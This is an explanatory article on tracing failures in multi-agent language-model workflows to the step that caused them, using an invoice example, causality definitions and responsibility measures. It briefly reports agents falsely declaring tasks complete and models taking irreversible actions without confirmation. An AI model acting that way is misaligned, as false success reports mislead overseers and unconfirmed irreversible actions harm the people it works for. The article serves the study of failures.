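# Tracing failures in automated AI workflows back to the model output that caused them

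## How errors pass from one model to the next in an automated workflow

An automated workflow is a sequence or graph of model calls, tool calls and checks that runs without a person between the steps. Most of the models are large language models, which take in text and produce text, and each works on what an earlier one wrote. A wrong final result may therefore come from a decision made many steps earlier. Failure attribution means trying to identify the component and the step responsible.

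Developers divide work this way because narrow tasks are easier to get right. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* recommends chains of model calls for work that splits cleanly into fixed parts. Some steps are tool calls, in which a model uses ordinary software, for example to search a database or send a payment. An agent is a model with a role, instructions and often tools that carries out one or more steps. Many workflows also have an orchestrator, the agent or program that plans the work and assigns tasks to the other agents. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* describes a typical arrangement, in which an expensive model plans and cheaper ones carry out the tasks. On a test of web research, this gave 96% of the expensive model's performance at 46% of the cost.

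Anthropic's guide reserves "workflow" for systems whose path a programmer fixed in advance, and "agent" for models that choose their own next step. The distinction matters less for tracing a failure, because both leave a series of model and tool calls, and "workflow" in the broad sense covers both. The series can be very long. According to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, one model coordinated more than 1,000 agents over eight days to build a prototype operating system.

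A step is one action by one component, together with its input and output. A trace is the ordered record of the steps in one run. A step that uses an earlier step's output is downstream of that step, and the earlier step is upstream of it. An error is a fault in one step's output, while a failure is a wrong final result of the workflow. An error does not always lead to a failure, because a later step may catch it.

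### An invoice paid in the wrong currency

Suppose a company pays its suppliers in dollars through a workflow of three models and a payment tool. An invoice arrives for 12,000 euros, which is $13,200 at a rate of 1.10 dollars to the euro. The reader model, which extracts the amount from the document, writes "12,000" and drops the currency. The converter model, which turns amounts into dollars, could request the missing currency, but it treats the figure as dollars and passes it on unchanged. The checker model has access to the invoice, including the euro sign, but approves the result. The payment tool sends $12,000, which leaves the supplier $1,200 short.

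| Component | Input | Output | Output that would have led to $13,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | The invoice | "12,000" | "12,000 euros" |
| Converter | "12,000" | $12,000 | A question about the currency |
| Checker | The invoice and the proposed $12,000 | Approval | Rejection |
| Payment tool | An approved order for $12,000 | A payment of $12,000 | (none: it pays what the order states) |

Correcting any one of the three models' outputs would have led to the right payment. If the converter had received "12,000 euros", it would have multiplied by 1.10. If it had asked about the currency, the answer would have been "euros". If the checker had rejected the payment, the amount would have been converted again. Whether each output counts as a cause depends on a formal test for causes, and who deserves the blame is a separate question.

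The case is invented, but companies do use software for such work. PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say* reports that an agent from the business-software company Coupa prepared 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million in its first five weeks. A person or a separate system had to approve the payments before the money was released.

The models' lapses are also common. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) identified 1,430 traces in which agents failed to use tools or evidence properly. In 300 of them, a relevant result was available, but an agent ignored it or did not share it. Outright misreading appeared in only 14. Unsupported assumptions and guesses, like the converter's, appeared in 764 traces. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of whether agents know when not to act, calls picking a value without asking "missing parameter blindness".

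### Failures without an error message

Ordinary software often stops with an error message when its input is invalid. If a currency program requires a code such as EUR and receives none, a programmer can look up the line where it stopped. A language model accepts almost any text and produces a fluent continuation. Both "12,000" and "$12,000" are well-formed amounts, so a log of the invoice run would show four completed steps and no warning. *Dittany* (2026), which proposes a way to repair failed runs, describes a general pattern in which an intermediate result looks plausible but lacks support, and the next agent builds a well-formed continuation on this unverified premise.

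Engineers call it a silent failure when a workflow returns a plausible answer that is wrong or too incomplete to use, and this may well be the most common kind of failure. In *MAESTRO*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 12 multi-agent systems at least 20 times each and classed about 75% of the failures as silent. Crashes and timeouts made up about 8%, and most of the rest were empty answers. These figures are rough, because the systems ran on small, cheap models and the results often differed when Ma and colleagues used several language models to sort the same failures by type.

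Tools can also fail silently. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) found that 11 of 15 public research web services respond to at least one plausible user mistake with a wrong number and the status code 200, which signals success. Some services ignore a filter whose name they do not recognise, and so count everything. In tests with such faults, an unguarded agent gave wrong answers 74.0% of the time. Adding a judge model that had no outside evidence still left about 70% of answers wrong.

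An agent's own report of success is also unreliable. AppWorld is a set of tasks in personal apps where the state of a database shows what happened. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that, among agent designs that explicitly declare a task complete, false declarations of success accounted for 75.8% of failures on AppWorld.

There is less evidence from daily use. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, documented 22 incidents over eight weeks in a single personal-assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. The system had 4,286 automated tests, yet a person reading the output caught roughly 70% of the failures. In one incident, a logging bug stored a web error page in place of news that a later model was supposed to analyze. The model then wrote an industry analysis of a nonexistent "platform crisis"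 at Hugging Face, a well-known site for sharing AI models. Wu included only incidents that went unnoticed at first, so the data can't be used to estimate how common such failures are, and they necessarily omit failures that nobody has noticed yet.

### How far an error travels

An error can change form as it moves downstream, which makes it harder to spot. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four agents (a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer) to turn company filings into financial reports. They altered 346 figures just after the first step. In their illustration, a false figure puts Boeing's costs at $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst computes an 8.3% rise from this figure, the writer attributes the rise to supply-chain disruptions, and the reviewer approves the reasoning. A judge model without access to the source documents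 flagged 72.0% of the altered figures in the researcher's output but only 50.9% in the reviewer's.

In a second experiment, 60.7% of the false figures survived to the end when nothing checked them. An automatic comparison with the source figures after every handoff cut this to 16.2%. Running the same comparison only at the end left 58.4%, though that number is less informative than it looks because the end check could detect errors but not correct them. Both experiments used older, small models. Unlike the invoice checker, the reviewer saw no source documents, so it could only test whether the report was consistent with itself.

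An agent that receives an error may adopt it, revise it or reject it, so many errors do not spread. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) fed false information into six kinds of workflow that answered multi-step questions. When all the agents that read the shared input received the same false information, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. The other agents' clean copies of the input probably account for much of the difference.

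*From Spark to Fire* (2026) reports that a planted error spread to every agent in five of six frameworks, including some with reviewers. The experimenters wrote the error into the first agent's standing instructions and counted the agents that adopted it, not wrong final answers. The two results are compatible because how far an error spreads depends heavily on where it enters and what else the downstream agents can see.

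### An earlier case: captions for photographs

Assigning blame in a chain of models was difficult even before language-model agents existed. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017) studied a system that captioned photographs with three machine-learning components. A Visual Detector listed words for what was in the picture, each with a confidence score. A Language Model, much simpler than today's and with no access to the picture, turned the words into 500 likely captions. A Caption Reranker compared the captions with the picture and chose the best match.

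Quality in such a system is a matter of degree. A word list can be mostly right and a caption fairly good, so there may be no point at which the output turned from correct to incorrect. Nobody has a specification for a good caption, that is, a statement of the correct output for any given input. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) contrasts this with a program that computes taxes, in which each component has a specification. If the deductions are wrong only because the income figure was wrong, the fault lies with the component that computed income.

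The components were also entangled, because the quality of one depended on what the others gave it and their responsibilities overlapped. One photograph received the caption "A blender sitting on top of a cake", though it showed no blender. The detector had listed "blender" with a low score of 0.57. The Language Model then used the word in an implausible sentence, which Kästner and colleagues note ranked only 108th among its 500 candidates. The Reranker picked that sentence despite the doubtful word. Nushi and colleagues concluded that no one could separate the three components' contributions to the final error.

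Their third obstacle, which they call non-monotonic error, is that fixing one part of a system can make the whole worse. In one example, a system captioned a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer", though there was no computer. With "computer" removed from the word list and the other words correct, the system described a person in glasses holding the bear. The Language Model rated a bear in glasses as unlikely, so it added a person wearing them. Components often come to compensate for their neighbours' usual mistakes, so correcting an earlier component can make the output of later ones worse.

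Nushi and colleagues could not tell what to repair by inspecting the outputs, so they paid crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online, to correct each component's output for 1,000 images. The workers added and removed words in the detector's lists, marked captions that were ungrammatical or made no sense, and picked the best of the Reranker's top ten captions. The researchers then fed the corrected output back into the system, ran the remaining components, and had workers rate the new captions.

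| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions | Gain in percentage points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – | – |
| Visual Detector | 68.0% | 10.2 | 18% |
| Language Model | 59.3% | 1.5 | 3% |
| Caption Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 | 27% |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 | 50% |

The 18%, 3% and 27% gains are relative increases in the number of satisfactory captions, so the detector's 18% means about ten more satisfactory captions in every hundred. The designers had assumed that improving the detector would help more than improving the Reranker, but they were wrong. This is partly because the Reranker acts last, so a worker's choice became the caption directly, whereas a corrected word list still had to pass through the Language Model. Better ranking could give at most 80.8% of the images a satisfactory caption, because the rest had none among their top ten.

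Non-monotonic error is faintly visible even in the averages. Correcting only the activities in the detector's lists lowered the satisfactory share from 57.8% to 57.1%. Correcting only the objects raised it to 69.1%, slightly more than the 68.0% from correcting both. The differences are only about ten images in a thousand, but in both comparisons the share was lower when the activities were corrected.

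The experiment measured the average benefit of a near-perfect version of each component, which is what a designer with a limited budget wants to know. It did not determine which component caused the blender caption.

### What language models add

The invoice case avoids the first of these obstacles because a payment is more clearly right or wrong than a caption, but many language-model workflows do not avoid it. In *Debugging multi-agent AI*, a post on the blog of the monitoring-software company Sentry, a developer describes a system in which one agent argued for a proposal, another argued against it, and a third weighed the two briefs. The verdicts kept leaning to one side. The opposing agent's searches had been returning a single generic result, although every entry in the trace had the status "ok". Its brief was therefore thin, and the third agent reasonably gave more weight to the better-sourced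 one.

Messages between agents create a separate difficulty. The captioning components exchanged data in a fixed format, and "blender" came with its score attached. Agents mostly write to each other in free text, so the receiver learns about a unit or a doubt only if the sender included it. Some omissions are deliberate. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes an agent that reads a customer's whole order history and passes on a summary of 50 to 100 tokens, roughly that many short words. This keeps the main agent's input short, but the main agent cannot notice what the summary left out.

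Instructions also lose detail when one model passes them to another. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), an early version of the system gave its agents short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One agent investigated the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

A language model usually samples its output, choosing each next word at random from a weighted set of likely ones, so the same input can produce different text. Ma and colleagues compared repeated runs of the same systems on scales from 0 to 1. The overlap in which agents called which others averaged 0.86, but the agreement in the order of the calls was only 0.65. Varying tool results and automatic retries also contribute to the differences. An analyst who corrects one output, re-runs the workflow and gets a better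 result may therefore have found the cause or may have had a luckier run.

Workflows can also contain loops. Nushi and colleagues restricted their method to systems without cycles, but a language-model workflow may send a draft back for revision many times or change its plan halfway. Ma and colleagues observed runs in which an executing agent found the correct answer and a replanning agent kept rejecting it until time ran out. Looking for the first wrong fact would miss that failure, because the executing agent's answer was right. Loops also make "upstream" and "downstream" ambiguous, since two agents that exchange drafts are each upstream of the other. Yu and colleagues avoid this problem by treating every call to an agent as a separate step and arranging the rounds in the order they ran.

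Lastly, some steps change the world outside the workflow. A bad caption can be discarded, but an agent that edits a database or sends an order changes the conditions for every later step, as Anthropic points out. *AgentAbstain* reports that several models took irreversible actions without asking for confirmation. In the invoice case, $12,000 has already left the account. If someone corrected the reader's output and reran the workflow with the payment tool still connected, the supplier would receive $13,200 on top of the first payment.

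## What it means for one output to cause a later failure

In the invoice case, the supplier would have received the right amount if the reader, the converter or the checker had worked correctly, so the output of each caused the failure in the most familiar sense. Each was a but-for cause, meaning an event without which the outcome would not have occurred. Courts use this test, and most recent formal definitions of causation start from it (Halpern, 2015, *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*).

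The test concerns one particular outcome. Failure attribution needs claims about a single run, such as "This dropped currency caused this underpayment." Averages over many runs, like those in the captioning experiment, can support a more general claim, such as "Dropped currencies lead to wrong payments."

All three models in the invoice case pass the test, so all three count as causes. The test does not rank them, because it gives each candidate only a yes or a no. Benchmarks often choose among causes by their order in the workflow. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), for example, picks the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, which in this case is the reader's step.

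The verdict also depends on which alternative outputs the analyst considers. If the reader had written "12,000 dollars", nothing would have changed, so the test needs a stated correct output for each step. If the analyst also considered the possibility of the payment tool sending $13,200 despite its order, the tool would become a fourth cause. Excluding that possibility is reasonable because the tool's only job is to pay the stated amount, but doing so relies on a judgment about how the workflow should work.

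### When correcting one step changes nothing

The but-for test does not work when a failure has more than one sufficient cause. Suppose two readers process each invoice separately, an ordinary program converts the amount, and there is no checker. The program uses a currency only if both readers report it, and otherwise assumes dollars. Both readers drop the euro sign, and the supplier again receives $12,000. Correcting either reader alone changes nothing, because the other still reports no currency. Neither reader is therefore a but-for cause, although together they produced the whole error.

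A fault further downstream can have the same effect even if it never operates. Suppose the payment tool in the original workflow also has an outdated limit that cuts any payment above $12,000 to $12,000. In the actual run, the order was for exactly $12,000, so the limit did nothing. But if the reader had written "12,000 euros", the tool would have cut the resulting $13,200 order to $12,000, and the supplier would still have been $1,200 short. Correcting only the converter or the checker fails for the same reason. Removing only the limit doesn't help either, because the order is still for $12,000. By the but-for test, no single fault caused the underpayment.

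Philosophers call this pattern pre-emption. In the standard example, which Halpern uses, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. Suzy's throw fails the but-for test because the bottle would have broken without it, yet most people would say that she broke the bottle. Similarly, if a workflow had several faults that were each enough to make it fail, an engineer who relied on the but-for test alone would find no cause.

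### A workflow as a system of equations

Repairing the test requires a precise description of what depends on what. A structural causal model provides one. It consists of variables and equations, and each equation gives the value of one variable as a function of others. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, write an agent's action as

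A = g(I, U)

where I is the information the agent has when it acts, U is a noise term and g is a fixed function. A fixed function may seem a poor description of a language model, which can answer the same input in different ways. The noise term takes care of this. It stands for all the chance in the sampling, so that I and U together leave only one possible action. Tool results and changes in the outside world have equations of the same form, each with its own noise. The full list of noise values in one run is called the context, and together with the equations it determines the entire trace.

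To find out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, the analyst makes an intervention, written A ← a′, which replaces the equation for A with the constant a′. The analyst then solves the remaining equations again with the same context. In the invoice case, the constant "12,000 euros" replaces the reader's equation. The analyst recomputes the converter's output from this value, and then the later steps, keeping every noise term the same. Steps upstream of the intervention don't change. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) models the runs of language-model agents this way.

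Holding the noise fixed is easy to get wrong. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) restored saved states of a test environment whose tools failed at random 20% of the time. The restored copy diverged from the original run in 20 of 24 cases, even though the snapshots were identical, because they did not include the current position in the stream of random numbers. When that position was restored too, all 24 matched.

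### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl used structural causal models to extend the but-for test. They published their definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern's modified version of 2015 is simpler than either. An event X = x, or a set of such events, is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

1. Both X = x and φ actually occurred.
2. There is another value x′, and a set of other variables W, such that φ would not have occurred if X had been x′ while the variables in W kept their actual values w. In symbols, [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
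3. X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

If W is empty, condition 2 is the but-for test, so every but-for cause is a cause under this definition. Condition 3 excludes irrelevant additions. Without it, as Halpern notes, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire.

Holding other variables fixed deals with pre-emption. If Suzy does not throw, and we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, the bottle stays whole, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not, because Suzy's rock did hit, and no choice of facts to hold fixed makes the outcome depend on his throw. In the invoice case, we hold fixed the fact that the payment limit did not reduce the payment. A correct reading then leads to $13,200, so the reader's output is a cause, and so are the converter's and the checker's. The limit is not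 a cause. This analysis identifies the causes in one run, but it is not a repair plan, since a company that corrected only the reader would still underpay its next large invoice.

The variant with two readers comes out differently. Let R₁ = 1 and R₂ = 1 mean that the first and second reader dropped the currency, and let F = 1 mean that the payment was wrong. Either lapse is enough, so

F = max(R₁, R₂)

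and in the actual run all three variables equal 1. Take the first reader alone and set R₁ to 0. The only other variable that could be frozen is R₂, whose actual value is 1, so F = max(0, 1) = 1. The failure remains, and R₁ = 1 is not a cause. By symmetry, neither is R₂ = 1. Now change both. F = max(0, 0) = 0, so condition 2 holds with nothing frozen, and condition 3 holds because neither lapse is enough alone. The cause is the pair of lapses, and Halpern calls each one "part of a cause".

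In Halpern and Pearl's earlier versions, the analyst can set other variables to values they did not actually have. The analyst can then suppose that the second reader was correct, which makes the first reader a cause in its own right. Halpern sees merit in both answers. The older versions match how people talk about causes, while the modified one distinguishes failures that needed every lapse from failures in which the lapses were redundant.

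The answer also depends on how finely the causal model describes the workflow. Suppose it has separate variables for a currency missing from the first report only, from the second only, and from both, and F = 1 if any of these equals 1. If we hold "missing from the second only" at its actual value of 0 and correct the first reader, "missing from both" also becomes 0 and the failure disappears, so the first reader is now a cause by itself. Halpern defends this result for a similar example about a forest fire, arguing that someone who includes such variables must care how the outcome came about. Still, two careful analysts can apply the same definition to the same trace and name different causes.

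Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition of causation is the right one. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) describes the Halpern–Pearl definitions as by far the most influential, but mentions dozens of papers that try to improve on them.

### Dividing responsibility among several causes

A list of causes does not show how much each one mattered. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a degree of responsibility equal to

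1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the event in question. If a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0, five other voters must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, each winning vote is already decisive and has a degree of 1.

Each reader's output matters only once the other reader is correct. One other thing must change, so k = 1 and each reader has a degree of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In the original workflow, k = 0 for each of the three models, so each has a degree of 1/(0 + 1) = 1. A degree measures how close an output came to deciding the outcome by itself. Degrees are not shares of a whole, since these three add up to 3.

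Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which is the expected degree of responsibility of an agent's action, given what the agent knew beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. That marksman's responsibility for the death is 1 and the others' is 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, suppose that, given the information available to the reader, the converter would be expected to ask about nine in ten missing currencies. The reader's blame for dropping a currency would be 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, although its responsibility after the failure is 1. Neither number determines legal or moral responsibility, which also depends on matters such as intention.

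A company that wants shares adding up to one can use the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. It starts from a run without lapses, adds the lapses one at a time, and gives the credit for the failure to the lapse that brings it about. It then averages the credit over every possible order. The three lapses in the original workflow can come in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders. The payment goes wrong only when all three are present, so the last one added always gets the credit. Each is last in two of the six orders, so each gets 2/6 = 1/3. In the example with two readers, one lapse is enough to cause the failure, so the first one added gets the credit. Each comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets 1/2.

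Shah uses the Shapley value because testing one step at a time mismeasures each step's responsibility for a joint failure. For example, a run might fail only if two steps both go wrong. If the analyst leaves one step wrong and varies the other, each step looks fully responsible, and the two effects add up to about 2. If the analyst also reruns the other step and it usually comes out right, each step looks almost irrelevant. The Shapley value assigns 0.5 to each step.

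Its weakness is that it ignores the actual course of events. The case of the outdated payment limit involves four faults, the limit and one lapse by each of three models. The limit alone is enough to cause an underpayment, but the lapses cause one only together. The limit therefore counts as the cause in every order except those in which it comes last, which gives it a share of 3/4. The three models split the remaining quarter, with 1/12 each.

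| Case | Single but-for causes | Causes under the modified definition | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original workflow | Each of the three models | Each of the three models | 1 each | 1/3 each |
| Two readers | None | Both readers together | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Outdated payment limit | None | Each of the three models | Models 1 or 1/2 each, limit 0 | Models 1/12 each, limit 3/4 |

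The models' degree in the last row is 1 if the analyst may suppose that the limit fails to cut an order for $13,200. If that is too far-fetched, the analyst must first remove the limit, which counts as one change and lowers the degree to 1/2. Chockler and Halpern discuss the same choice for Suzy and Billy. The Shapley value of 3/4 may be a good guide to what the company should repair, but it describes this run poorly because the limit did nothing.

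### Agents that react to one another

Freezing a variable is fairly harmless when it records that a rock missed. It is more doubtful when the variable is an agent's action, because the agent would have seen something different and responded to it. Triantafyllou and colleagues give the example of a bodyguard who can put an antidote in a victim's water or wine. The antidote works only if it is in the same drink as the poison, but an assassin watches the bodyguard and poisons the other drink. In the actual case, the bodyguard puts the antidote in the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies.

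Under the but-for test, only the assassin caused the death. If the bodyguard had put the antidote in the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water and the victim would still have died. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition also counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause, because it lets the analyst keep the poison in the wine while moving the antidote there, and the victim then survives. Triantafyllou and colleagues find this wrong because the bodyguard had no control over the outcome. Halpern recommends setting aside abnormal suppositions in some problem cases, but here that would rule out every cause, including the assassin.

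The but-for test can also wrongly count a decision not to act as a cause. Suppose an assassin poisons the victim's water at the first opportunity, and would have done so at the second if the water had still been clean. Saving the victim requires changing what the assassin did on both occasions, so the test, applied to sets of actions, includes the decision not to poison the water the second time among the causes of death. The same problem arises when a planning agent sends a bad order and would have sent it again if the first had been blocked.

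Triantafyllou and colleagues' amended definition starts from a smallest set of actions that would have averted the outcome if changed together. An action in the set is part of the cause if its agent would have had the same information in the changed run as in the actual one. Otherwise, the change to that action is only a condition under which the others count as causes. The first poisoning is therefore the cause, and abstaining the second time is a condition. In the bodyguard case, changing the assassin's action is enough to avert the outcome, so the bodyguard's choice is not in the set.

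The researchers measured how often the definitions disagree using a team version of Goofspiel, a game in which players bid cards for prizes. Two agents following simple fixed rules played two opponents who chose partly at random, and the researchers analyzed games that the agents did not win. One five-round draw yielded 19 combinations of causes, alternative actions and conditions that would have turned it into a win. In six-round games, the two agents took 12 actions in total. In at least half of these games, the modified Halpern–Pearl definition counted two or more actions as parts of causes that the amended definition would treat as conditions, and the but-for test counted three or more.

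Correcting the verdicts changed the agents' degrees of responsibility. The largest total shift in any sampled game was between 50% and 112%, depending on the formula for dividing responsibility. The total adds the changes for both agents, so it can exceed 100%. A typical shift may be much smaller. The formula matters even when the definition of a cause stays the same. In the five-round draw, most of the responsibility moved from one agent to the other as the researchers switched to formulas that used more detail about the causes.

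The researchers also assumed that they knew all the noise in each game. In *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) drop this assumption and average the degrees of responsibility over the noise values that could have produced the observed game. They find that the result can still be inaccurate, even with unlimited computing power. With limited computing power, an exact search for causes also quickly becomes infeasible as the number of actions grows.

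### What a sampled output would have been

Knowing exactly how a model behaves is not enough to determine what it would have written in a particular run if its input had been different. Suppose the checker approves a wrong order half the time, whether or not the order carries a note reading "currency unconfirmed". In the actual run there was no note, and the checker approved the order. We can't tell from the approval rate whether a note would have stopped the payment in that run.

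The noise can be treated as a coin toss. Heads might mean approval and tails rejection, with or without a note. In that case the coin came up heads for this payment, which was approved without a note, and adding one would have changed nothing. Alternatively, heads might mean approval without a note and rejection with one, while tails means the reverse. In that case a note would certainly have stopped this payment. Under both descriptions, the checker approves half of all runs with a note and half of all runs without one. Testing cannot tell the descriptions apart, because each toss shows what the checker does either with a note or without one, never both.

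Statisticians call such a counterfactual non-identifiable, meaning that several models fit the data equally well but imply different answers. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) gives an example in which the probability of a different output is 1 under one noise model and 0 under another.

One response is to assume a particular form of noise. The part of a language model that draws each token (a word or part of a word) from the weighted set is called the sampler. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, use a sampler that chooses

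T = the token t with the highest value of log Dₜ + Uₜ

where Dₜ is the probability of token t, and Uₜ is a random number drawn separately for each token from a bell-shaped but lopsided curve called the Gumbel distribution. This is the Gumbel-max method. It selects each token exactly as often as its probability requires.

Suppose that token A has probability 0.6 and token B has 0.4, and that the random numbers are 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B. Each token's score is the natural log of its probability plus its random number, which gives −0.51 + 0.3 = −0.21 for A and −0.92 + 0.5 = −0.42 for B, so A is chosen. If a change upstream raises A's probability to 0.7 and lowers B's to 0.3, the same random numbers give scores of −0.06 and −0.70, and A is chosen again. When the random numbers stay the same, the chosen token can be replaced only by a token that has gained probability relative to it. Chatzi and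 colleagues rely on this property, called counterfactual stability.

A more familiar sampler lays the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability, and picks the token at a random point. Suppose the converter must name a currency, and the tokens on the line are pounds (0.3), dollars (0.3) and euros (0.4), in that order. The random point is 0.55, so the sampler picks dollars. If an upstream correction rules out pounds and leaves the other two in the same proportion, dollars run from 0 to 0.43 and euros from 0.43 to 1, so the same point now gives euros. If Gumbel-max had picked dollars at first, it would still pick dollars after the correction, because the scores for dollars and euros rise by equal amounts. Both samplers produce each answer with the same probability, but they can give different results for whether the correction would have prevented the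 payment error.

Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random-number generator at each position, change a token, and let the model regenerate the text after it with the same random numbers. In tests on two small models, Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B, with 4,000 altered outputs for each comparison, this text stayed closer to the original than text generated with new random numbers. On Llama, the only model on which they tried both samplers, it stayed closer with Gumbel-max than with the sampler based on a line. Even so, when they renamed a story's heroine from Lyra to Maeve, the next sentences hardly changed, but the sad ending became a happy one. If nobody saved the random numbers, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) gives a way to infer values that would have produced the observed text.

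Whether stability is desirable depends on the purpose. According to *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025), the Gumbel-max method always raises the probability of the token the model actually produced. Beckers objects that this is the wrong bias for explanations, where the goal is to find small changes in the input that would have led to a different output. In failure attribution, this bias would tend to hide upstream causes, because downstream models would too often repeat their original outputs when an upstream output is changed.

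Beckers proposes to treat the sampling as truly random, with no hidden noise to recover. An analyst can then find out what a model would have written for a different input by running it on that input. This also works for commercial models whose samplers cannot be inspected. However, the answer becomes a probability. A note would have stopped the wrong payment with a probability of one half, and on this view there is no further fact about what the checker would have done.

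## Which step counts as the decisive error

In the invoice case, the reader, the converter and the checker all caused the underpayment. An engineer who wants to repair the workflow, or a researcher who wants to test methods of failure attribution, usually needs to identify a single step. Researchers call this step the decisive error and broadly agree that correcting it would have turned the failed run into a success. They differ on which step to choose when several corrections would have worked, and on how the rest of the workflow may behave after a correction. These differences matter because most benchmarks mark a method wrong if it picks any step other than the labelled one.

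### The earliest correction that would have worked

The usual definition comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, a paper that also introduced Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs with a responsible agent and step labelled in each. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. The analyst replaces a mistake by agent i at step t with a correct action, which gives an altered run τ′, and then computes

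Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0, and otherwise 0

A mistake with Δ = 1 is a decisive error. If a run contains several, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest, meaning the one with the smallest t. In the invoice case, Δ is 1 for the reader at step 1, the converter at step 2 and the checker at step 3, so this rule selects the reader's mistake.

Δ is the but-for test applied to mistakes, so a mistake passes if the failure would not have happened without it. When several mistakes pass, choosing the earliest is only a way to break the tie. *ReCast* (2026) also chooses the earliest, and states that the root cause is unique "by definition".

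This rule suits an engineer who wants to stop errors at their origin, since every later step then works from clean input. It is a poor way to evaluate checkers. A checker acts after the steps it checks, so its failure to catch a mistake can't be the decisive error if correcting the original mistake would also have worked. A company that investigated a hundred such invoices would attribute every failure to the reader, and might never notice that its checker approves everything.

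Some researchers break ties differently. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses preset principles to separate the step that introduced an error from steps that only carried it out, passed it on or exposed it. This method also picks the reader. In *DeFA* (2026), a judge model (a language model that reads the trace and picks a step) compares how directly each candidate explains the failure. In one example, the failure runs from step 12 through step 16 to step 19, and the judge picks step 16, as the benchmark's annotators did.

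### How much help the later steps get

Correcting a step changes the input of the steps after it, so a definition has to state what those later steps do after the correction. Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Read literally, that wording lets almost any repair succeed. With the outdated payment limit, for example, the run still fails if only the reader is corrected. But if the analyst may also adjust the payment tool, the run succeeds and the reader's omission becomes decisive.

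Even a harmless slip can pass this test. Suppose the reader reports the euros correctly but misspells the supplier's name, and the converter then uses the wrong exchange rate. The analyst corrects the spelling, also corrects the converter's rate, and gets the right payment. The misspelling is the earliest mistake, so it counts as the decisive error. Zhang and colleagues can't have intended this, since they note that not every mistake leads to failure. They probably meant that later agents respond sensibly to the corrected input, but their formula doesn't limit how much the analyst can correct in later steps.

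Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, remove the help. They assume an oracle, an imaginary source that knows the ideal action at every step. The analyst keeps the run up to step t, substitutes the ideal action, and lets the same agents continue under the same instructions and the same order of turns. If R(τ, t) is the resulting run, the candidates are

K(τ) = { t : τ fails and R(τ, t) succeeds }

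and the decisive step is the smallest t in K(τ). In the original invoice workflow this is again the reader's step, because the existing converter would turn "12,000 euros" into $13,200. With the payment limit, K(τ) is empty and the run has no decisive step. That is awkward for a benchmark that needs one label per run, but it is useful to an engineer deciding on a repair, because no single correction would have saved that workflow.

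Two of the premises are hard to meet. One is that R(τ, t) has a definite result. When models sample their outputs, a rerun succeeds only with some probability. If the converter mishandles one correct reading in ten, a single rerun with the reading corrected would fail one time in ten, and the reader's error would then not count as decisive. A workable version would need repeated runs and a threshold, such as success in more than half of them, and the choice of threshold could change which step counts as decisive. In practice, Xia and colleagues use a judge model to estimate from the trace which correction would have worked, without rerunning anything.

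The other premise is that each step has one ideal action. When the converter receives a number without a currency, it could ask for the currency or refuse to process the invoice, and a cautious company might accept either. Asking leads to the right payment and refusing leads to no payment, so the converter's error is decisive only if the oracle's ideal action is to ask.

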